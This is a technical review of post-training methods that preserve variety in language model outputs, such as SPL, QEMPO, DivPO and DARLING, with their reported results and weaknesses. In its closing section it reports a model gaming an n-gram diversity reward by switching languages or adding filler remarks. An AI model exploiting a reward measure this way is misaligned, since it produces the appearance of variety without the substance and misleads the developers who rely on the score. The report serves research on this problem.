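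If every comparison in the dataset had the same split, a disagreement rate of 37% would correspond to a vote of about 76 to 24. A proportional policy would then choose the less popular output about a quarter of the time. That is a serious fault if the minority votes are errors, but fair representation if they reflect different tastes.

We can't tell errors from tastes by the votes alone. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would help, because they would often change a vote that was a random error but not one that reflected a settled taste. A developer could also follow the majority on arithmetic prompts while preserving the split on prompts about jokes or politics. Using a single β for all prompts doesn't make these distinctions.

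### How much variety is worth

Scoring whole sets of outputs doesn't remove the inherent part of the trade-off. If a developer scores a model by its average quality plus λ times its entropy, the best distribution is p_t with t equal to λ, so choosing λ means choosing a point on the frontier. In the example with 100 outputs, a λ of 4 gives an effective number of 90 and an average quality of 6.6, which few users would want. The developer has to judge whether this is too much variety, because no formula can determine that.

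Recovering the variety that doesn't lower quality is much easier, because almost any small λ is enough. At a λ of 0.5, the best distribution has an effective number just above 20 and an average quality of 8.995. Even a developer who is unsure how much users value variety can therefore avoid a model that repeats one of 20 equally good outputs.

For some uses, the value of variety follows from how many outputs the user sees. Suppose 80% of users like only output A and 20% like only output B, and a user is satisfied if at least one of the outputs shown is the one they like. The table compares a model that always gives A with one that gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time:

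| Outputs shown | Users satisfied, always A | Users satisfied, 80–20 mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 80% | 93% |

When people see only one output, always giving the majority's choice is better, and scoring outputs one at a time leads to the right model. If they see two or more, a mix is better, and a model that deliberately showed one of each kind would satisfy everyone. Scoring the outputs as a set needs no separate weight for variety, but it requires knowing how many outputs people will look at and which people like which outputs, and votes pooled across raters don't include either piece of information.

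## Training methods that change the target distribution

At its exact optimum, ordinary preference tuning keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for equally good outputs and turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Several groups have changed the training objective so that its optimum is more varied. Most report more diversity with little or no loss of quality, but only some compared their models with an ordinarily trained one across a range of sampling settings. Most of the experiments below used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

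### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

In the usual training objective, a single weight, β, controls both parts of the KL penalty, the cross-entropy and the policy's own entropy. Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight in Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which maximizes:

average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Here H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy. Ordinary preference tuning is the case where α equals β. The best policy is:

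π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

The optimal policy under SPL is the ordinary optimal policy raised to the power β/α, so α/β acts as a sequence-level temperature, fixed during training. SPL also has a version without a reward model, which differs from DPO only in weighting the policy's log probabilities by α instead of β.

Take the previous section's example with 100 outputs, 20 rated 9 and 80 rated 5, and a reference model that gives one good output a probability of 50%. If the ratings serve as rewards and β is 0.1, the best policies are:

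| α/β | Average quality | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary tuning) | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 13 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 19 |
| 11 | 8.6 | 31 |

The first increases in α recover most of the lost variety without lowering quality, because the worse outputs are still too unlikely to appear. At the highest α, about 9% of outputs are bad.

To test this on chat, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences with DPO and with SPL, using values of α/β from 1 to 11. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. They plotted separate DPO curves for temperature alone and for temperature combined with each of min-p, top-p and top-k sampling. SPL beat DPO with temperature alone on all nine plots and beat all four DPO variants on six. SPL's quality also fell at high values of α/β, but its text never became mostly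 nonsense, as DPO's did at temperatures slightly above those tested.

Comparing whole curves gives better evidence of outward movement than comparing single points, but the test used only one cut-off value per sampler and no temperature below 1. Three of the nine plots measure quality by cross-entropy with the reference model, which rewards resemblance to that model and is part of the training objective. The result also comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

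A second experiment used mathematics problems and a different Mistral-7B model. The table gives the share of hard problems solved within 128 attempts:

| Method | GSM8K, hard | MATH, hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 1 | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 54.1% | 30.6% |
| DPO, temperature 1.2 | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.1 | 58.3% | 29.2% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.2 | 43.1% | 31.9% |

On GSM8K, the best SPL setting beats ordinary DPO by about 10 percentage points and temperature-scaled DPO by about 4. On MATH, it beats them by 4 points and 1 point, respectively. Each test has at most 200 hard problems, so a 4-point lead is a difference of fewer than ten problems.

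DPO at a temperature of 1 was generally best on easy and medium problems, although DPO at a temperature of 1.1 came first on the easy MATH problems at 128 attempts. At a temperature of 1, DPO solved 9.0% of the medium GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 5.8% for the better SPL setting. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p to both methods, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL on the hard MATH problems. SPL's clearest advantage in problem-solving therefore disappears when both methods use this better sampler.

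SPL also improved the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions, with little change in accuracy. This result is weak evidence about the trade-off because, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge, token-level temperature also works well on such questions.

### The case for less entropy

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, propose H-DPO, which uses the same loss as SPL. SPL gives entropy a higher weight than cross-entropy, but H-DPO mostly gives it a lower one, which makes the policy sharper than DPO would.

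Omura and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty can preserve too much spread. In a small demonstration, they fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing reverse KL placed the curve across both peaks, including the low-probability region between them. When they reduced the weight on entropy to 0.6, the curve settled on one peak. A language model that covered the region between peaks might produce text that is unlikely under the reference model. Users often lower the temperature after training to sharpen the distribution, but Omura and colleagues would rather sharpen it through the training objective.

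They trained a Mistral-7B model three times at each setting. The first column gives the weight on entropy relative to cross-entropy, which corresponds to α/β in SPL:

| Relative weight | Entropy at temperature 1 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 |
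| 0.8 | 0.98 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 |

MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. A slight reduction improved all four scores, though the gain on GSM8K was about as large as the variation between training runs.

The sharper models can be as varied in use as the others, because a user can raise their temperature. When Omura and colleagues varied the temperature on MMLU-Pro, models with a lower weight had more entropy at the same accuracy. Comparing models across a range of temperatures is fair, but entropy is a poor measure of useful variety on exam questions, because most of the entropy probably comes from how the model words its reasoning.

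Sharper models also generally solved more GSM8K problems within a given number of attempts. For most numbers of attempts, DPO itself did best at a temperature of 0.5, lower than any used in the SPL experiments, so the SPL comparison may have understated DPO, at least on easier problems. On HumanEval, the models hardly differed when given many attempts, but a weight of 1.1 did better beyond 100 attempts. So both papers find that extra entropy helps most when a user can make many attempts at problems the model seldom solves.

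### Maximizing entropy at a fixed quality

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* starts from the frontier itself. Its method, QEMPO, looks for the policy with the most entropy among those whose average reward is at least as high as that of the best RLHF policy. The solution is:

π*(y) ∝ exp(λ · r(y))

This is the distribution p_t from the previous section, with reward as the quality score and t equal to 1/λ. The reference model has disappeared from the formula, so its preferences among equally good outputs no longer matter. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the divergence from the reference model, which gives:

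π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ₂/(λ₂+1)) · exp(λ₁ · r(y)/(λ₂+1))

Setting α = (λ₂+1)/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁ turns QEMPO-KL's formula into SPL's, although the paper presents the two methods as distinct. Their losses for training on preference pairs are also identical. The main QEMPO-KL experiment is equivalent to SPL with a β of 0.01 and a sequence-level temperature of 1.4.

Removing the reference model is safe when there are few possible outputs, but language models can produce a vast number of texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, nearly all gibberish. At the paper's main setting of 1/λ = 0.004, a reward advantage of 5 makes a coherent text about 10⁵⁴³ times as likely as any one piece of gibberish, but the gibberish texts together would still receive almost all the probability. The quality constraint should prevent this, but the experiments fix λ by hand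 instead of adjusting it until the constraint holds. In practice, the model stays coherent because training starts from a competent model and changes it only slightly.

The danger appeared in the paper's reinforcement learning runs, where entropy rose too far and reward fell sharply until the researchers applied the entropy-raising term only to correct outputs. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar pattern in work that weakens or removes the KL penalty. Doing so can increase the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts at each, but it often destabilizes training or lowers first-attempt accuracy.

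The main experiment trained four instruction-tuned models on preference pairs. GPT-4o scored their answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-round chat questions, and the diversity score averages lexical, semantic and syntactic measures. Each cell gives diversity, then quality:

| Model | RLHF | SPL | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.79, 5.68 | 43.63, 5.15 | 43.77, 5.82 | 44.10, 5.55 |
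| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.36, 6.30 | 42.71, 6.29 | 42.90, 6.54 | 42.52, 6.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.95, 7.90 | 40.75, 7.82 | 38.72, 7.92 | 38.34, 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.03, 7.80 | 37.19, 6.71 | 39.24, 7.84 | 39.74, 7.31 |

QEMPO scores higher than RLHF on both quality and diversity for all four models. For the two larger models, however, the quality gains are only 0.02 and 0.04, no more than the variation between repeated runs. The diversity gains are clearer, but each method was sampled at only one setting, so a slightly higher temperature might have given the RLHF models similar diversity. The tuning was also uneven. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers tried five values of λ for QEMPO and reported the one with the highest quality, but they reported only one value of β for RLHF.

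SPL did badly on both Llama models. The cause must lie in the chosen settings or the training runs, because SPL has the same loss as QEMPO-KL. The shared loss rules out the paper's explanation, which is that SPL treats entropy and cross-entropy separately. The results show that this kind of training is sensitive to the choice of settings.

On mathematics problems with checkable answers, Qwen2.5-7B had about the same first-attempt accuracy whether trained with QEMPO or RLHF. As the number of attempts increased towards 100, the QEMPO model solved more problems than the RLHF model, especially on the harder datasets. This test also had no temperature sweep.

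### Making all good outputs equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual objective, including its KL penalty, but change the rewards. By their formula for the ratio of two probabilities, two outputs are equally likely under the best policy when:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · ln [π_ref(y₂) / π_ref(y₁)]

Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), creates this condition for all the good outputs. It picks an anchor z, a good output that the reference model finds likely, and raises the rewards of good outputs that the reference model finds less likely. The condition requires a new reward of:

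r(z) + β · ln [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

Other outputs keep their original rewards, so the policy stays near the reference model on prompts where nothing is good enough.

In the example with 100 outputs, the anchor would be the good output with 50% probability. With β = 0.05, each of the other 19 good outputs needs a reward about 0.23 higher than the anchor's. The best policy then produces all 20 good outputs equally often, with an average quality of 9.0 and an effective number of 20 instead of 2.5.

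GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. They report that it increased diversity without reducing quality and that it works with either direction of the KL penalty. Their theory explains why this is possible, but it doesn't predict how a MARA model would compare with an ordinary model sampled at a well-chosen temperature. A better target helps only if training can reach it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that, when β is small, a model that can't represent its target will tend to collapse instead of approaching it.

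The target has its own weaknesses. It gives equal probability to each acceptable output rather than each idea, so a joke with 1,000 acceptable wordings would be 100 times as likely as one with ten. It also loses some of the reference model's protection against reward errors, because any text that the reward model wrongly accepts becomes as likely as a good answer, however improbable it was under the reference model.

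### Dividing the reward by the outcome's frequency

Sinha and colleagues blame collapse on the way training reinforces common outcomes more strongly than rare ones. Their correction, inverse probability scaling (IPS), divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it. The probabilities of outcomes i and j then change as follows, where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes:

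d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = (r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) · R

If two outcomes have equal rewards, the first term is zero and the second moves their probabilities closer together. In the earlier example of two good outcomes at 50% and 10%, ordinary training widens the gap at a rate of 0.16, while IPS narrows it at a rate of 0.8. IPS training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

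For GRPO, the method estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in the group of sampled outputs. Suppose a model gives ten correct answers to a problem, eight of them A and two of them B. Dividing the reward of 1 for a correct answer by the answer's frequency gives each A a reward of 1.25 and each B a reward of 5. The group's average reward is 2, so training now discourages A and encourages B.

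Making each output's probability proportional to its reward works well when a checker gives 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, because every valid answer then becomes equally likely. It works poorly with graded ratings. In the example with 100 outputs, the best policy would have an average quality of 6.2 and an effective number of 97, which is far more variety than most users would want. The result also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Rewards of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 33% and 67%, but adding 10 to both gives 48% and 52%. A reward model learnt from human comparisons has no natural zero, so IPS isn't directly suited to preference tuning.

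The main language experiment used Gemma-3 4B and HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have several valid answers. The table gives the share of all valid answers that each trained model found with the same number of samples. FlowRL is another method designed to match the distribution of rewards:

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
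| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with IPS | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than those of SPL or QEMPO, and they concern valid answers, not just different wording. But the researchers didn't vary the sampling temperature, and this score doesn't show how many invalid answers each model gave. IPS also needs careful tuning. The 43.9% on the causal graphs came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and a limit on how far rewards can be scaled up. With groups of only four samples, the model found 17.6%, barely more than GRPO.

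In a drug design test with a model of about 5 million parameters and a budget of 10,000 evaluations, IPS raised the number of different molecules above a quality threshold from 5,695 to 7,371. At a stricter threshold, the number rose from 418 to 1,580. Because only molecules above the threshold were counted, the gain is harder to explain as a simple exchange of quality for diversity.

Puzzles and molecules suit IPS because a program can tell when two outputs are the same. Long answers from a chat assistant almost never repeat word for word, so each would have the same frequency in its group, and dividing by that frequency would change nothing. Applying IPS to stories or advice would first require grouping outputs by meaning. Sinha and colleagues warn that frequency estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes, and that the method doesn't directly apply to PPO with a learned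 value estimate.

### Keeping variety in supervised training

Changing the preference objective may not recover variety that supervised fine-tuning has already removed. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to cross-entropy, the usual next-token loss, as a cause. On a small dataset, this loss encourages the model to concentrate on the few answers in the data and neglect other plausible ones.

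*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) replaces cross-entropy loss with Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM). In theory, GEM minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the data distribution while rewarding entropy. With an entropy weight of γ, the best policy is the data distribution raised to the power 1/(1+γ) and rescaled. If γ is 1, a split of 80% to 20% in the data becomes 67% to 33%. GEM treats learning as a transfer of probability from other tokens to the one in the training text. Cross-entropy loss moves probability indiscriminately and without limit, while GEM makes fewer, more targeted changes, which preserves more of what the model learnt in pretraining.

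The GEM experiments cover models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, a wider range than the studies of SPL, H-DPO, QEMPO or IPS. With repeated sampling, GEM improved Llama-3.1-8B by 5 points in chat and 8 points in programming compared with cross-entropy training, and it often matched the baseline with half as many samples. It also reduced the alignment tax, the loss of existing abilities during tuning, by 83%. These gains are useful to anyone who draws several outputs and picks the best, but they don't by themselves establish outward movement, because a model with a higher effective temperature can also gain from repeated sampling.

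In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified case to explain why lowering the temperature can improve precision, while raising it often fails to improve recall. They conclude that temperature works well as a control only if training has aimed for coverage, so they replace the usual likelihood loss with losses based on precision and recall. They report a substantially better trade-off than likelihood training with temperature scaling, which is the right kind of baseline. However, precision doesn't measure how highly people rate the outputs.

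Their approach implies training a broad model and lowering its temperature when quality matters. H-DPO suggests the reverse, training a sharp model and raising its temperature when variety matters. Both can succeed by their own measures, because raising the temperature always restores some entropy but may not restore the missing kinds of output. If a user wants those kinds of output, the broad model is the safer starting point.

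## Training methods that reward differences between outputs

Dividing a reward by an answer's frequency helps little with stories or advice. Other methods compare the outputs sampled for the same prompt and set each output's score or weight by how much it differs from the rest. One of these methods, DARLING, produced higher quality and diversity than standard reinforcement learning. Most of the others increased diversity but slightly reduced quality.

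Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two are paraphrases of each other, each with a quality of 0.8. The third is a different joke with a quality of 0.7, and the fourth is nonsense with a quality of 0.2. A simple diversity score for each output is the share of the other three that differ from it in meaning. Each paraphrase scores 2/3 and the other two outputs score 1, so the nonsense gets the same diversity score as the good third joke.

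### Preferring rare good outputs

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's loss and change only the pairs of outputs it learns from. Their method, DivPO, builds a pair as follows:

1. Draw a pool of outputs for one prompt.
2. Score each output with a reward model.
3. Form a top set from the outputs whose scores lie within ρ percent of the score range from the highest score, and a bottom set in the same way from the lowest.
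4. Choose the most unusual output in the top set and reject the most common one in the bottom set.
5. Apply the ordinary DPO loss to this pair.

The scores in the example span 0.6, so with a ρ of 30%, the top set contains the outputs that score within 0.18 of the best. These are the three real jokes, and DivPO chooses the third, whereas ordinary DPO would choose one of the paraphrases. Both methods reject the nonsense, whose low score rules it out however unusual it is.

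An output counts as unusual if it contains words that are rare in the pool of outputs, if a language model judges it different from the others, or if the model being trained gives it a low probability. The last measure doesn't use the other outputs, but it estimates how likely the model is to produce the same text again.

In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It named more than 10% of them Astrid. Diversity is the number of different values divided by the number of correctly formatted outputs, averaged over the three attributes. The trained models in the table learnt from fresh samples throughout training:

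| Model | Diversity | Reward | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 0.140 | 100.0% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 | 100.0% |
| DivPO with word frequency | 54.1% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

DivPO's outputs are more than six times as diverse as DPO's, with no loss of reward. This is reported as a 45.6% improvement, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points. Quality is easy to maintain on this task, though, because almost any name, city and job is acceptable.

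In a second task, models generated five keywords for a story with a given title. With a ρ of 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more unique words than DPO, but its average reward was 6.4% lower. With ρ varied from 1% to 50%, DivPO was at least as diverse as every baseline at any given reward. The baselines included the starting model at several temperatures and DPO at several values of β, but not the DPO model at several temperatures. The same reward model both selected the training pairs and scored the results.

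The gain shrank when the starting model turned the keywords into full stories. Stories from its own keywords scored 766 for unique words, with an average reward of 0.1609. Stories from DivPO's keywords scored 737 with a reward of 0.1625 at a ρ of 10%, and 784 with a reward of 0.1603 at 20%. A line between those two settings passes almost exactly through the starting model's result, so for full stories DivPO seems to have moved along the existing trade-off between diversity and reward.

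*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024), which appeared a few months before DivPO, takes the more direct approach of pairing groups of outputs, so training can prefer one set of stories over another. The paper reports a clear advantage over single-output DPO in fiction, but the method needs preference data about groups.

### Giving unusual stories more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all the preference pairs but weight them differently. They used stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts, with readers' upvotes as the measure of quality. One training step works as follows:

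1. Take a pair of stories for the same prompt, with the one that has more upvotes as the winner.
2. Compute the winner's deviation, its average distance from the other stories for that prompt. Embeddings supply the distances and can represent meaning, style or both.
3. Rescale the deviations for each prompt so that the smallest is 0 and they add up to the number of stories.
4. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by the winner's rescaled deviation.

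If the rescaling is linear, the four jokes get weights of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Pairs that the third joke wins count double, and pairs that a paraphrase wins don't count. The nonsense also has a weight of 2, but this does no harm because it never wins a pair. The siblings here are human stories in a fixed dataset, not the model's own outputs, so the weights don't change if the model starts repeating itself.

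Chung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then generated four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. Weighting DPO by differences in both meaning and style raised both kinds of diversity over ordinary DPO, with little or no loss of quality. Two of the versions that weighted only one kind of difference did lose quality. The best Llama model came close to the human stories in semantic diversity but scored slightly lower on quality than GPT-4o prompted for varied stories. The evaluation used the same embedding models as the training and a reward model that had learnt from the same kind of upvotes, so its scores are not independent of the training signals.

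Five of the researchers also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They judged the weighted model's set more diverse than ordinary DPO's in 62% of cases and less diverse in 26%, but they barely agreed with one another on these diversity judgments (Krippendorff's alpha 0.12). They judged the weighted model's set to contain the best story in 50% of cases and ordinary DPO's in 34%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The weighted model won every diversity comparison against GPT-4o and 68% of the quality comparisons, but GPT-4o hadn't been trained on these Reddit stories.

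Some of the added variety may come from not following the prompt. Given a prompt in which someone tells a trembling lover "You are king now", GPT-4o wrote four stories about self-doubt in a new role. The summaries of two of the weighted model's four stories describe a couple sheltering from a storm and a child who meets spirits while diving, with no mention of a king or a promotion.

Quality fell when the method had at most four stories per prompt, probably because many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to DPO's level but reduced diversity somewhat.

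The same experiments provide an independent test of DivPO. Its outputs were slightly more diverse than DPO's in most settings and usually scored slightly higher on quality, but Chung and colleagues' method produced more diverse outputs than either.

### Adding or multiplying

Reinforcement learning uses a number for every output instead of pairs, so a developer has to combine quality and diversity into one reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply them. Their method, DARLING, modifies GRPO, and each step works as follows:

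1. Draw eight responses to a prompt.
2. Score each one for quality with a reward model or a correctness check.
3. Use a trained classifier to decide, for each pair of responses, whether they mean the same thing.
4. Compute each response's diversity as the share of the other seven that differ from it.
5. Multiply quality by diversity.
6. Subtract the group's average from each product to get the response's advantage, which determines whether training raises or lowers its probability.

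The alternative is to add diversity to quality, with a weight λ. For the four jokes, the advantages are:

| Scoring rule | Each paraphrase | Different joke | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | +0.18 | +0.08 | −0.43 |
| Quality + diversity (λ = 1) | +0.01 | +0.24 | −0.26 |
| Quality + 3 × diversity (λ = 3) | −0.33 | +0.58 | +0.08 |
| Quality × diversity | +0.04 | +0.21 | −0.29 |

When training rewards only quality, it favours the paraphrases most. Multiplying quality by diversity favours the third joke and still discourages the nonsense. Adding them has a similar effect when λ is 1, but when λ is 3 it encourages the nonsense and discourages two good jokes. This happens because addition gives good and bad text the same bonus for being unusual, so a large enough bonus can outweigh any difference in quality.

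Multiplying quality by diversity also changes the probabilities at which training settles. If a model tells a joke with probability p, another sample differs from it with probability 1 − p, so the joke's expected reward is its quality times 1 − p. Suppose the model knows only two jokes, with qualities of 1.0 and 0.8. Without a KL penalty, training settles when their expected rewards are equal, at probabilities of 56% and 44%, whereas training on quality alone would raise the better joke's probability to 100%.

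However, multiplication works only if bad outputs have a quality close to zero. Like IPS, it depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every quality score gives the nonsense an advantage of +1.4 and each paraphrase −1.6. A correctness check avoids this problem because it gives a wrong answer a quality of exactly zero, so the reward is also zero however unusual the answer is.

Li and colleagues found only small differences between multiplying and adding quality and diversity scores after putting them on a common scale. Multiplication had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval (55.2% against 53.2%) and produced slightly more distinct answers (5.49 against 5.23), while addition did slightly better in creative writing (69.2% against 68.8%). The small differences are plausible because adding standardized scores in the four-joke example also gives the nonsense the lowest total. The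 main advantage of multiplication is that the developer doesn't have to choose λ.

### What DARLING achieved

For chat, Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval and on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard, another set of chat requests, with GPT-4o as the judge of both. The last column counts distinct answers on NoveltyBench:

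| Model | AlpacaEval | Creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| with DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| with GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| with GRPO, no rescaling | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| with DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| with DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

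DARLING beats GRPO on both quality and diversity at both model sizes, but part of the quality gain comes from a separate change. GRPO normally divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which amplifies noise when the rewards are close together, and DARLING omits this step. When GRPO omits it too, DARLING's gain in diversity remains large, but its quality lead falls from 6.4 points to 2.6 on AlpacaEval and from 7.7 points to 0.7 in creative writing, where the remaining lead is well within the margin of error.

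Li and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, and DARLING's quality-diversity curve lay beyond GRPO's for both models. This is better evidence than most papers offer that a method moves the curve outward, but the test was not fully independent. DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the one that counts distinct answers on NoveltyBench, so any faults in those labels would affect both the training reward and the diversity score.

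The improvement also wasn't uniform. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, the 8-billion-parameter DARLING model won 31.1% of comparisons and the GRPO model won 33.9%, a difference that may be noise. In one printed example, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model names three different shops in four answers, but justifies each choice at length.

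The results on mathematics are easier to interpret because a program checks the answers. Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base trained on 10,000 problems, with a new classifier that judged whether two solutions were equivalent. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, the smaller model's results were:

| Training | First attempt | Within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
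| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

With the 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING beat GRPO by 1.9 points on the first attempt and by 10.2 points within 128 attempts, so it does more than spread out the same answers. The researchers suggest that rewarding diversity makes the model explore more during training, so it finds correct solutions that GRPO misses. Raising the temperature after training is no substitute, since in Yue and colleagues' tests, doing so until the model's entropy matched the base model's did not restore lost coverage.

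### Rewarding success within k attempts

For problems with checkable answers, developers can reward a group of attempts without measuring how they differ. Success at the first attempt serves as a proxy for quality, and success within k attempts (pass@k) as a proxy for useful variety. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a group of k attempts a reward of 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise. All k attempts share this reward, so a wrong attempt is penalized less if another in its group is correct.

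In the simplest version, a step samples many attempts and splits them into groups of k. Drawing the groups at random from a smaller pool, with attempts allowed to appear in several groups, gives similar results with a quarter of the sampling. The final version averages over every possible group with a formula. If N attempts include W wrong ones, and C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the average group reward is:

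R = 1 − C(W,k) / C(N,k)

With σ = √(R(1 − R)), the advantages are:

correct attempt: (1 − R) / σ

wrong attempt: [1 − R − C(W−1,k−1) / C(N−1,k−1)] / σ

For four attempts and a k of 2, they compare with ordinary training as follows:

| Correct attempts | Ordinary, correct | Ordinary, wrong | k = 2, correct | k = 2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
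| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

When three attempts are correct, every pair contains at least one correct attempt, so training makes no further updates on that problem. Ordinary training would keep updating the model towards the solutions it is already most likely to produce. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) cites a proposal that these continued updates allow base models to overtake trained ones when both have many attempts.

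Training on pass@k doesn't distinguish between two different correct solutions and two paraphrases of one. For a single problem with a success rate of p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is highest when p is 1, so a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the maximum score. The objective favours variety only indirectly, by giving less weight to problems the model already solves and by penalizing failed attempts less.

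Chen and colleagues tested it on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles, and on questions about images. Each cell gives success at the first attempt, then within k attempts:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | Seed1.5-VL-Small, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7%, 10.1% | 10.9%, 21.6% | 62.9%, 76.4% |
| First attempt | 12.9%, 21.3% | 45.2%, 56.0% | 63.7%, 78.9% |
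| k attempts | 17.9%, 29.8% | 44.5%, 57.4% | 63.0%, 80.0% |
| k attempts, then first attempt | 30.8%, 40.6% | 46.8%, 57.9% | 64.4%, 80.7% |

The smallest model improved on both first-attempt success and success within k attempts. The other two improved within k attempts but lost 0.7 points on the first, so the paper's claim that the method doesn't harm first-attempt success is only approximately true. A second stage of ordinary training recovered the loss and put all three models ahead on both measures, though the extra training may account for part of that gain. Much of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain also came from cryptographic puzzles, where its first-attempt success rose from 1.2% with ordinary training to 96.9% with both stages. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% on those puzzles with ordinary training alone.

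Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of pass@k training doesn't come simply from rewarding some wrong answers, since giving full reward to a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers made the model worse. A direct bonus for entropy also didn't match pass@k training, and the largest bonus they tried could make the model collapse.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on pass@k can lower first-attempt success because an update that helps one prompt can hurt another. Suppose an update raises success on a hard problem from 5% to 6% but lowers it on an easy one from 80% to 70%. Average success within ten attempts rises from 70% to 73%, because the model still almost always solves the easy problem within ten attempts, but average first-attempt success falls from 42.5% to 38%. The small losses in Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation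 but don't prove it.

### Gaming the diversity measure

A diversity reward measures diversity imperfectly, and training can exploit its errors just as it exploits those of a reward model. Li and colleagues saw this when they replaced DARLING's classifier with the share of four-word sequences that appear in only one response. On mathematics problems, the model often switched to another language or added remarks about the problem's difficulty, which produced new word sequences without a new solution. First-attempt success fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's 23.4%, even though the reward still multiplied quality by diversity. In chat, the model trained with this reward matched DARLING on quality but gave only 3.59 distinct answers, compared with DARLING's 5.49.

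Measures of lexical diversity can miss a loss of variety in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that lexical diversity stayed level or rose through post-training while semantic diversity fell. Diversity measures may also give higher scores to outputs of a particular length, so *Diverse, not Short* selects preference pairs of similar length. It reports that training on only 3,000 pairs consistently increased diversity, while the effect on quality ranged from a minor loss to a gain, depending on the task and model.

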